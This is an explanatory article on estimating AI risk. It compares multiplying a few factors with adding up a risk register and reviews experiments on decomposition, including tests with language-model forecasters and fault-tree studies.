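# Rough decomposition estimates and detailed risk registers as ways to quantify AI risk

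## Two ways to put a number on a risk

Quantifying a risk means estimating how likely a harm is and how large it would be. People do this to compare one danger with another, or with the cost of preventing it. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but most of the harms that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause have no such record. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) names this lack of historical data as an immediate obstacle, along with a poor understanding of how the systems work inside. Estimates of AI risk therefore mostly come from splitting the risk into parts that people can measure or at least guess. One way is to multiply a handful of factors, and the other is to list what could go wrong, score each item and add up the results.

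"Risk" has several technical meanings, and Touzet and colleagues draw on two from safety engineering. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined a risk in 1981 as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The shorter definition in the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 is the probability of harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the probability of each possible outcome by its harm and add up the results, usually for one year. The total is called the expected loss. A 1% yearly chance of losing $5 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $50,000 a year, but a small firm could budget for the $50,000 and might go bankrupt from the $5 million. Expected loss works well for comparing costs over many years or many risks, but badly for harms that allow no recovery.

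A rough decomposition estimate splits a quantity into a few factors, puts a guess or a bound on each and multiplies them. A direct estimate judges the final number without splitting it (some psychologists call this "global" or "holistic"). Rough decomposition estimates are commonly called "Fermi estimates", after the physicist Enrico Fermi. He was ten miles from the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, and dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave passed. In *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, he wrote that the scraps shifted about 2½ metres, which he took to match the blast of ten thousand tons of TNT.

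A risk register is a list of hazards or scenarios, each with a likelihood, a severity and usually an owner and a countermeasure. The template in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has one row per risk, with columns for a description, the likelihood, the impact, the planned response and its cost, the person responsible, the current status, and an "exposure" that combines likelihood and impact. If the exposures are numbers, adding them up gives an estimate of total exposure. Many registers instead use words such as "high" and "moderate", which can't be added.

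### Multiplying a few factors

*The Art of Approximation in Science and Engineering* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, estimates US oil imports from figures any driver might know. The country has about 300 million people and roughly one car for each. A car covers 10,000 miles a year at 25 miles per gallon, and a barrel holds around 40 gallons. That makes 3 billion barrels a year. Including other uses of oil doubles the figure, and counting only imported oil halves it, so the estimate stays at 3 billion. The true figure for 2006 was 3.7 billion.

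The usual yardstick for such a result is the error ratio: the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1. For the oil estimate it is about 1.2. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and an estimate is right to the order of magnitude if it is within about a factor of three of the truth. (Three is roughly half of ten on a logarithmic scale, since 3 × 3 is nearly 10.)

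Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. Suppose an estimate multiplies four guesses, each with a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3 of the truth. If all four are too low by a factor of 3, the product is too low by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. This can easily happen when the same misjudgement affects all four. If the errors are independent, some guesses will be too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel. Their logarithms add like the steps of a random walk, which typically ends about √n steps from its start after n equal steps. Four errors therefore count as two steps, and the 90% range of the product is a factor of 3² = 9 either way.

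"Uncertain by a factor of 3" means little without the probability that the true value lies within that factor. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010), which applies the same arithmetic to nuclear reactions, states factor uncertainties at 68% probability. A factor of 3 at 68% is equivalent to a factor of about 6 at 90%.

The MIT OpenCourseWare notes contain a small model of why splitting should help at all. The lecturer supposes that people misjudge the exponent of an unfamiliar number by a third. A true value of 10¹² then comes out as 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ in a direct estimate, wrong by a factor of 10,000 in either case. Now split the number into 16 equal factors of about 5.6. Under the same rule, each guess is either 3.2 or 10, with even odds. Of four random runs in the notes, two gave products about 30 times too low, one was 3 times too low and one was 10 times too high. That is a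 large improvement, but all of it comes from the independence of the 16 guesses. If they all err low together, the product is 10⁸, exactly what the direct estimate gave. The notes suggest that more subdivision is better, and that seems right only as long as each new factor brings a new error with it. (Experiments with human estimators find that splitting often helps, though not always.)

Averaging estimates can do little to reduce errors they share. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 estimation questions to 15 open-weight language models, about 350 times each, and measured how much averaging on the log scale improved the answers. Averaging thirty answers would have cut the error by 74–79% if the errors had been independent and unbiased, but the cut was only 1.7% for the median model. A model asked the same question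 again made nearly the same mistake, and different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions.

Averaging repeated answers differs from multiplying factors, so the 1.7% does not directly apply to multiplication. All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which is more worrying when factors are multiplied. An estimator with that bias who multiplies four small probabilities would tend to set all four too high, and the error in the result would move towards the factor of 81 instead of the factor of 9.

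### Bounds, and when a bound is enough

An estimator who can't defend a single guess may still be able to give bounds that the number is unlikely to fall outside. Suppose they are fairly sure that a quantity lies between 10 and 100,000. The ordinary average of the bounds is 50,005, which is about half the upper bound and barely depends on the lower one. The geometric mean, the square root of the two bounds multiplied together, is √(10 × 100,000) = 1,000, which is a factor of 100 from either bound and midway between them on a log scale. *Geometric mean extension for data sets with zeros* (2018) makes the same argument for data: when values span several orders of magnitude, the largest ones dominate the arithmetic mean. The lower bound must be above zero, because a zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the upper bound is.

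Bounds on the factors give bounds on the product. Multiplying all the upper bounds gives a far too pessimistic forecast, since every factor would have to be at its worst at once. But if even that number is below the level at which anyone would act, more work on the factors wouldn't change the decision.

A lower bound can also settle a question, as Fermi's estimate of the Trinity bomb's yield did. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, puts Fermi's 10 kilotons at about 40% of the modern figure of 25 ± 2 kilotons. Fermi's figure was a lower bound because part of the bomb's energy left as radiation and never reached the blast wave. Katz notes that this was sufficient to declare the test a success.

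Fermi left no account of the calculation. Katz reconstructs it by dividing the energy in the passing wave, about 1.5 kilotons, by 15%, the share of the yield that the theory of the time put into a blast wave at that distance. A numerical calculation from the mid-1940s implied a share of only 1.6%. Using that share instead would have given an impossible 90 kilotons.

### Median, mean and simulation

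The geometric mean of two bounds is a median, so the truth is as likely to be above it as below. An expected loss needs the mean, which is higher, sometimes much higher, when the range spans orders of magnitude. If we use 10 to 100,000 again, now as a 90% range around a median of 1,000, the upper bound is 99,000 above the median and the lower bound is only 990 below it, so the high values pull the mean up. The standard distribution for such a range is the lognormal, which is a bell curve on the log scale. A product of many independent factors also tends towards this shape. The mean of a lognormal is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. For this range, σ is about 2.8 and the mean is about 50,000, fifty times the median.

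A commenter on *making better estimates with scarce information*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that modellers often use the geometric mean of two percentiles as their point estimate, which is too low if they want an expected value.

The formula stops being useful once the factors have ranges of different shapes, but a Monte Carlo simulation still works. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, stores the result and repeats this many thousands of times. The stored results show the median, the mean and how often the product exceeds any given level. For new technologies, the ranges often come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for asking specialists for probabilities or quantities, with ranges.

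Simulation adds no knowledge about the risk. If the program draws each factor independently, its output will have the narrower spread that independent errors produce, even if the specialists' errors are correlated. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

### Adding up a list

Most rows of a numerical register are themselves products of two numbers, a likelihood and a cost. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025; ERM stands for enterprise risk management) uses the example of a payroll system. The company's security leaders estimate a 50–70% chance of an attack, and a successful attack would cost between $1.7 million and $2.4 million, most likely $2 million. Taking the midpoint likelihood of 60%, the exposure for the row is 0.6 × $2 million = $1.2 million. NIST also gives a range of $1.02 million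 to $1.44 million, which varies the cost but holds the likelihood at 60%. Varying both widens the range to between $0.85 million and $1.68 million.

The row also seems to leave out the chance that an attack succeeds. It multiplies the 60% chance of an attack by the $2 million cost of a *successful* attack. Another example in the same guidance, about a hospital database, includes this factor. It multiplies a 70% chance that a hacking group targets the database by a 30% chance that the group succeeds, which gives 21%. Applying that 30% to the payroll row would reduce its estimate from $1.2 million to $360,000. Leaving out a probability has the same effect as setting it to 1, so it makes the estimate too high whenever the true probability is lower.

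A row that someone forgets counts as 0, which pushes the total down. This is the best-known weakness of lists, and experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. NIST advises searching for rows in two directions. A hospital can start from what it needs to protect, such as patient records, and ask what might damage them. It can also start from threats, such as ransomware or a broken network switch, and ask what they would lead to. If both searches turn up the same risk under different names, it counts twice, which pushes the total up.

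If one factor of a product is wrong by a factor of 10, so is the result, but the effect of an error in a sum depends on the row's share of the total. A tenfold error in a row worth 1% of the total moves the total by about 9%, while the same error in the largest row can dominate the total. Most of the effort should therefore go to the few largest rows. Dependence between rows is also less of a problem than dependence between factors, because expected losses add up correctly even when the scenarios tend to occur together, although the range around the total gets wider.

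### One risk, both ways

Suppose an online shop for household appliances is about to launch a customer-service chatbot and wants to know how much wrong answers will cost it in a year. A rough decomposition estimate might multiply four made-up numbers: 1 million questions a year, 2% of answers wrong, 5% of wrong answers leading to a cost for the shop, and $40 per costly case. That gives 1,000 costly cases and a loss of $40,000 a year.

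If each factor has a 90% range that extends a factor of 3 either way and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the loss is about $4,400 to $360,000. If the errors all move together, it is roughly $500 to $3.2 million. One draw of a Monte Carlo simulation might combine 1.8 million questions, 1.1% answered wrongly, 8% of those errors costly, and a cost of $30 per case, for a loss of about $47,500. If the factors are lognormal and independent, many such draws would have a median near $40,000 and a mean near $98,000. If the errors move together, the mean is about $1.4 million, so dependence between factors that are multiplied raises the expected loss as well as the spread.

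Whether the estimate is good enough depends on the decision. If the chatbot saves the shop $5 million a year in staff costs, even $3.2 million of losses would not change the decision to launch it. But the shop can't use the estimate to decide whether to spend $50,000 a year on people who check the chatbot's answers.

A register for the same chatbot might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Expected cases a year | Cost per case | Expected yearly loss |
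|---|---|---|---|
| Promises a refund that the rules do not allow; the shop pays | 400 | $45 | $18,000 |
| Quotes a wrong price to one customer; the shop honours it | 120 | $50 | $6,000 |
| Recommends the wrong spare part; the goods come back | 150 | $40 | $6,000 |
| Gives a wrong delivery date; the shop sends a voucher | 100 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Quotes the same wrong price to everyone for a weekend after a faulty update | 0.04 | $1,500,000 | $60,000 |
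| Draws a fine from a consumer-protection agency | 0.03 | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | | | $121,000 |

The register's total is three times the $40,000 from the four factors. The difference comes from the two rare events, which make up about three quarters of the register's total. The average cost per case should in principle have included them, but someone who guesses $40 is thinking of ordinary complaints. The faulty update only comes to mind when someone deliberately asks what else could happen.

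For ordinary mistakes, the register gives 770 cases and $31,000, which is lower than the four-factor estimate of 1,000 cases and $40,000. Some of that gap may be noise, but some probably comes from mistakes that nobody thought to list, such as wrong advice about gift cards. The four-factor estimate includes those mistakes because "2% of answers wrong" covers every kind of wrong answer.

The register may also overstate the risk in one place. Suppose the $1.5 million for the bad weekend already includes a 50% chance of the $1 million fine. Then two of the three percentage points in the last row come from that same weekend, and the total counts $20,000 twice.

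The extra detail has not made the total much more reliable. Half of it depends on the 4% chance of a faulty update, which is as much of a guess as anything in the four-factor estimate. If the right number is 12%, the total doubles to $241,000. The shop does gain a better idea of where to spend money, since the register points towards testing updates before they go live, whereas the four factors point towards reducing the chatbot's errors in general.

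Both methods use decomposition and differ mainly in how far they take it. If the shop splits its costly cases into ordinary mistakes and mass mistakes, the rough estimate becomes a register with two rows. If it gives every row its own chain of factors, the register becomes a bottom-up model, a quantified model that builds the total risk from many separately estimated scenarios, steps or component failures. The engineering version is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which computes accident frequencies from chains of events and component failures. In bottom-up models of AI misuse, many of the inputs are estimates of uplift, which is how much using AI increases the number of attackers, their success rate or the damage they cause.

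A more detailed model can use more measurements, but it also has more inputs that somebody has to guess. The shop could write its four-factor estimate in ten minutes. A bottom-up model with an error rate for every type of question might take its engineers months, and its estimate would still be far too low if none of them thought of the faulty update.

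## Experiments on multiplying estimated factors

A rough decomposition estimate beats a direct estimate only if people guess the factors better than they would have guessed the answer. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly by asking students for numbers that the experimenters could look up. Decomposition usually helped when the number was large and unfamiliar, and often made estimates less accurate when it wasn't. Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of one-off events, and there is much less evidence on doing that.

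### Almanac questions

In an early test, *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 Wharton School students up to five questions. A random half of each class gave direct estimates. The other half answered a chain of smaller questions, which the researchers had written without knowing the true answers. To estimate how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970 (the answer is 51 million), for example, these students guessed the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs each Polaroid owner used and the share of the film that was colour. The students giving direct estimates could have split the questions themselves, but few wrote down any calculations.

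The students took part in three groups, which gives 13 comparisons between the methods. The median error ratio of the decomposed estimates was lower in 11 of them, equal in one and slightly higher in the remaining one (6.0 against 5.9). Decomposition did little to improve estimates of the number of US families, where the median direct estimate was already within a factor of 1.4. It helped much more with the weight of the US tobacco crop, where 64% of the direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, against 20% of the decomposed ones. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only about 25 people per method, and the median error ratio of the direct tobacco estimates was 9 in one group and 103 in another.

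The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards advertising a chewing gum Philadelphia high schools sent in for a contest. The answer was 66.5 million. Direct estimates had median error ratios of 831 and 351 in the two groups that got the question, and splitting it only brought these down to 148 and 185. In the split version, the students in the experiment had to guess the population of metropolitan Philadelphia, the share of people in high school, the share of those who took part and the number of cards per participant. If the area had about 5 million people and 7% of them were in high school, the true total is 190 cards for every high school student, including those who sent none. Splitting the question therefore moved most of the difficulty into the number of cards per participant, which was still nearly impossible to guess.

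In *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988) varied how much help five groups got with 16 estimation questions, such as how many people US hospitals employ. One group received a complete recipe: it estimated every part and combined the parts as instructed. Another received the same parts without the arithmetic, then estimated the final answer. Two more groups listed their own factors, one with a number for each and one without, and the last group got no help. Accuracy and agreement between participants generally rose with the amount of structure. The researchers note that people estimating real problems aren't given a recipe, which limits how far the result applies.

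### When splitting helps and when it hurts

People may estimate large numbers badly because they have no feel for them and choose a number that sounds more reasonable. As an example of this lack of feel, *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) notes that the 1975 paper misprinted the 66.5 million postcards as 66.5 billion, and that later papers cited the figure without anyone questioning it.

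If this is the problem, splitting should help mainly with quantities that are both extreme and uncertain. MacGregor and Armstrong first checked this using data from the 1988 study. They picked out six questions with answers of more than seven digits and wide disagreement between participants, such as US consumption of gasoline and cigarettes. The median error ratio on these was 99.3 for direct estimates and 3.0 for decomposed ones. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting slightly increased the median error ratio, from 1.8 to 2.3.

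These ratios compare a group's average answer with the truth. Averaging removes most of the random differences between people, so an error of a factor of 99 means that the group as a whole was strongly biased. The reanalysis is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers chose the cut-offs when they already had the data, and five of the 16 questions fell into neither category.

Their new experiment was a better test. They recruited 280 people through a University of Oregon newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table gives the geometric mean of participants' error ratios for each method.

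| Quantity | True value | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
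| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly 20-fold, but that figure is the median difference between the two error ratios. Dividing the ratios seems more natural, and gives a median improvement of about 3.4-fold. By the same measure, splitting typically multiplied the error on the small quantities by 1.4.

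The car accidents show splitting at its best. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, so even the upper end was 16 times too low. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million, which includes the true 24 million. (The published numbers don't quite fit together. If a quarter of the decomposed estimates were below 1.2 million and another quarter above 63 million, the average error ratio must have been at least 2.7, not 1.9. The improvement is probably large either way.)

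According to MacGregor and Armstrong, decomposition works when the quantity is hard to estimate directly, people make smaller relative errors on the parts than on the whole, and the errors on the parts are not strongly correlated. The wheat harvest met all three conditions, and splitting the estimate into parts cut its error from 46 to 7.

The cases where splitting failed violate different conditions. Most people roughly know how many presidents there have been, so splitting that question could improve the estimate only a little and could add an error at several steps. *TV Guide*'s circulation was hard to guess directly, but participants did no better on the parts. The same seems true of the question about bank failures, although on both questions the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

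Splitting failed most clearly on the question about Argentine immigrants. The middle half of the direct estimates ran from 2,000 to 20,000, which includes the true value of 2,800. With splitting, the middle half ran from 4,000 to 550,000. Participants disagreed about each part as much as they had about the answer, and their errors were not independent. One of the factors was the US population, but the median error there was only twofold, so most of the error came from the other factors. Getting from hundreds of millions of people down to 2,800 requires some very small fractions, and participants probably set those too high. People who guess directly don't have to start from the whole population.

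These conditions are harder to apply in advance than afterwards because an estimator doesn't know the errors. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest using disagreement instead. They propose trying both methods on a small group and keeping the direct estimates if people agree more closely on those than on the parts or the recombined answer. If we compare only the spread of the final answers, this rule gives the better method for five of the six large quantities in their data. The exception is car accidents, where splitting helped most. The direct estimates there varied less than the decomposed ones but were far too low.

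Decomposition also didn't make people precise. Over all ten questions, 10.9% of direct estimates and 9.0% of decomposed ones were within 10% of the truth, while participants had expected 39% and 33%. Decomposition helped people avoid very large errors, which is usually what matters for a risk that nobody can estimate to within a factor of 100. It would not help much with a decision that depends on a factor of 1.5.

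### Do the errors cancel?

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found that splitting a quantity into parts had no significant effect on the accuracy of people's middle estimates or on how well their probability distributions matched the truth. Participants gave a distribution for each of a set of almanac quantities, including a value that they thought the truth had only a 1% chance of exceeding. Some did this directly, some for parts that the experimenters had chosen, and some for parts of their own choosing. The result does not support the usual argument for splitting, which is that some factors will come out too high and others too low, so the errors will partly cancel.

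Decomposition did change the direction of the errors. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and the truth was often above participants' 99th percentile. Decomposed estimates tended to be too high, and the truth was often below participants' 1st percentile. If the errors on the parts had been independent and unbiased, the products would have fallen on both sides of the truth. Instead, the errors seem to have tended in the same direction, so multiplying the parts replaced a downward bias with an upward one.

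This is hard to reconcile with the large gains in the other experiments. MacGregor and Armstrong report that Henrion and colleagues even told participants the US population, and that participants rated the parts as easier to estimate than the whole. So parts can feel easier to estimate without the final answer improving. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* advises splitting an estimate when people can estimate the parts "more accurately or more confidently" than the target. The advice to split when people are more confident about the parts looks doubtful to the extent that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

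The same work recommends splitting a problem in several different ways and combining the results, which seems more promising. If a direct estimate is too low and a decomposed one is too high, the errors can partly offset each other. Two decompositions that share a biased factor protect less against error, so the alternatives should use different inputs, not just arrange the same ones differently.

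It is also unclear how much of the benefit remains when estimators must choose the factors themselves. Henrion and colleagues found no difference between the participants' own splits and the experimenters'. In a small side test, Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who split two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. Those who made their own splits did worse on both problems, but not significantly.

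Training doesn't seem to add much either. In *Creating algorithms as an aid to judgment*, participants saw a wrong answer to a factual question and had to decide whether it was too high or too low. They then took a tutorial on splitting such questions and wrote a calculation for each of four more questions. Most managed to write one, but the share of correct decisions rose only from 65% to 69%, on a task where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The experiments with the largest improvements all used factors that researchers had chosen.

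### From quantities to probabilities

Researchers can check an estimate of the number of car accidents against an almanac, but they can't check a 10% chance of a particular catastrophe this way, because 10% is compatible with the catastrophe happening or not happening. They can only score many such forecasts together. The factors differ in the same way. A survey could measure the share of families with a Polaroid camera, but not the chance that a government ignores a warning next year.

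The reason splitting worked may not apply to probabilities either. It helped people avoid numbers in the millions, whereas a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Very small probabilities could be a partial exception. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people overestimate very small numbers for the same reason they underestimate very large ones. Their example is the yearly chance that an American dies of botulism, which they put at 1 in 100 million. But that rate can be checked against death records, and no such records exist for a disaster that has never happened.

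MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1993 study by Hora, Dodd and Hora on decomposition in probability assessment. It found decomposed estimates more accurate for three quantities of at least eight digits, including the 1986 sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. Participants gave probabilities for different values of a fixed number, so the study adds evidence about estimating large quantities, not about estimating the probability of an event.

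In *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) had graduate business students give probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. Suppose the question is whether a city has more than a million inhabitants, and a student isn't sure whether it is the capital of its country. The student might give a 50% chance that it is the capital, an 80% chance that it has more than a million inhabitants if it is, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The probability is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%. Probabilities from this method were more accurate than direct ones, and changed less when the students answered the questionnaire again.

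The researchers attribute the gain to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme answers. The arithmetic in the example supports this. If each of the three inputs has an independent random error of 10 percentage points, the result has an error of √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7 points. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a general expression for this kind of random error. The result must also lie between the two conditional answers, 30% and 80%, so it can't be more extreme than both.

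A chain of steps that must all happen lacks this protection. Its probability is the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second *given* the first, and so on. The product is lower than every factor unless some steps are certain, and errors in the same direction compound with each step. If the true chance of each of five steps is 90% and a cautious estimator says 80% every time, the result is 33% instead of 59%. Kleinmuntz and colleagues found a benefit from averaging probabilities, which is little evidence about the effect of multiplying them.

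Forecasters often multiply the probabilities of several steps, and several writers have argued that this reliably gives too low a number (an objection that comes up again with Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe from power-seeking AI). *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds hardly any experiments that would settle the matter. It relies on a 2006 review of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few comparisons of decomposed forecasts with a control group. The successes in the review mostly came from forecasting from a series of past values, such as monthly sales, by separating the trend from seasonal swings, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of five political events.

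The review also warns that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when answering so many questions tires people out. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* similarly warns that "dogmatic decompositions" can lead to worse conclusions than unaided judgment if they sacrifice simplicity. Neither point shows that multiplying probabilities generally fails. The post got its present title after a commenter objected that the evidence against the method was about as weak as the evidence for it. The question is still open, and anyone who multiplies probabilities has to defend the particular chain they chose.

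### Tests on AI forecasters

Language models make such comparisons easier to run because they can answer hundreds of questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested splitting on 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a drug by the end of the year. For each question, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions, which OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then used the results as extra evidence, alongside the ordinary research, to estimate the final probability directly, without multiplying the subquestion forecasts.

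The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. About 29% of the events in the full question set happened, so someone who said 29% every time would score about 0.21.

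Subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. The 95% intervals overlap heavily, at 0.122–0.161 without subquestions and 0.115–0.149 with them, but this is weak evidence against a real improvement because both versions answered the same questions. A sample with many hard questions makes both scores worse and leaves the difference between them mostly intact. For a better check, Bosse and colleagues redrew 500 questions from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and compared the two scores. They did this 10,000 times, and the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the draws. They call the improvement significant in their abstract, but 94.4% corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

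Even if the improvement is real, splitting the question may not be the cause. The version with subquestions got more research, most of it two days later, when more news was available. A fairer comparison would put the same extra research into the original question.

Bosse and colleagues separate two components of the score: calibration (whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time) and refinement (how well the forecasts distinguish events that happen from events that don't). With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement got slightly worse, from 0.091 to 0.083. The model got better at attaching the right probability to its opinion, but not at telling which events would happen. This resembles the 1996 result, where going through a related event mainly made people's probabilities less noisy and less extreme.

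*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a test in which four people make 70 forecasts in an afternoon, but a much larger test is needed. If forecasts vary as much as they did for Bosse and colleagues, a test with 70 questions could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.03 or more, which is over three times the improvement from using subquestions.

Testing on more questions of this kind would still show little about how well a method estimates the chance of rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 100. The estimate is a hundred times too high, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001. A method could score well on questions about drug approvals and elections and still be wrong by orders of magnitude on the probabilities that matter most for catastrophic risk.

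Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of thirty small language models reduced the error on estimation questions by only 1.7%. For the median model, error shared across its answers to the same question made up 91% of the variance, so thirty answers are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1 independent ones. Letting the models read each other's answers and revise their own cut their disagreement by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than that of their separate teams, but the mixture didn't significantly beat the best of the five.

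All of these were open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, run with extended reasoning switched off. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier models and didn't let any model look up values for its factors. Stronger systems might choose much better factors, so these results don't show how large their errors would be.

The experiment also tested multiplication directly. In the baseline, the prompt told the models to break the question into factors, but the required format put the final number before the factors. In the other version, the models listed their factors and a program multiplied them. This raised the team's average error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 3.5. The share of answers off by more than a factor of 100 rose from 52% to 67%. Giving the models a list of reference values, such as the world's population and the density of steel, increased the error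 further.

Asking for factors did no harm in itself. In six of the models, the prompt that asked for factors reduced error by 0.20 orders of magnitude compared with an older prompt that asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The newer prompt also warned about dropped powers of ten, which may explain part of the gain. Problems arose when the listed factors alone determined the answer. A model that writes its number first can settle on a plausible one even if its factors imply something else, but a program multiplies whatever factors it gets. People in the 1988 experiment did best when they followed the arithmetic exactly, but the researchers had chosen the factors for them. The small models had to choose their own, and multiplying badly chosen factors exactly doesn't correct the estimate.

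## Experiments on listing causes one by one

The total risk estimated from a list of causes depends on which causes the list names and how finely it splits them. In experiments, people gave too little weight to causes that a list left out, and usually gave a category more weight when they saw its parts named. The first error lowers a risk register's total and the second raises it. They can partly cancel, but the register's division of risk among causes will still be wrong. The usual remedies only partly correct these errors.

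### The car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw them for complex systems such as nuclear reactors. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start, and asked college students to estimate how many of every 100 such failures came from each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups each saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers told every group that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

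Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average answers, in percent:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | missing |
| Starting system | 19.5 | missing | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | missing |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | missing | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | missing |
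| Mischief | 5.1 | missing | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| "Other" if it had absorbed the missing branches | | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The branches missing from the first short tree accounted for 39% of failures in the full tree. Only about a sixth of that share moved to "other", and the rest went to the remaining branches. With the second short tree, a little over a quarter of the missing share moved to "other".

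Professional mechanics, with about 15 years of experience on average, did better than lay people. The 13 who saw the full tree gave 6.0% to "other". The 16 who saw the first short tree gave it 21.5%, when 44.1% would have been consistent with the full-tree answers, so about two fifths of the omitted causes' share moved to "other". Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, although the groups were small and most of the omitted share still went to the causes that remained on the tree.

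This experiment uses other people's answers about the full tree as its benchmark, rather than garage records, so it measures consistency and not accuracy. The students may also have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes. That assumption is sensible for a diagram in a psychology experiment but dangerous for a manager reading a risk register.

A register's rows also don't have to add up to 100, unlike the tree's branches, so leaving out a cause could make the whole risk look smaller. A second study suggests that it does. People who saw a short tree judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did.

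Adding detail within a branch made little difference. Once a branch had a name, people could estimate how large it would look with all its details filled in, so adding a missing row to a register probably helps more than describing an existing one at length. Splitting a branch in two had a larger effect, with people attributing about 30% more failures to the same set of problems than when the tree showed them as one branch.

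### Naming the parts

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found the same kind of increase with causes of death. One group of participants put the probability that a US death had a natural cause at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Psychologists use the term "unpacking effect" for the tendency of a more detailed description to raise the judged probability. They call judgements subadditive when the separately judged parts add up to more than the whole.

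Support theory assumes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a "support", which is the strength of the evidence people find for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)), where s is support. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely and each has a support of 1 when named. When people judge one of them, the other three should have a combined support of 3, but they might get only 2 if they are grouped as "anything else". People would then give the named outcome a probability of 1 / (1 + 2) = 33%, and the judgements for all four outcomes would add up to 133%.

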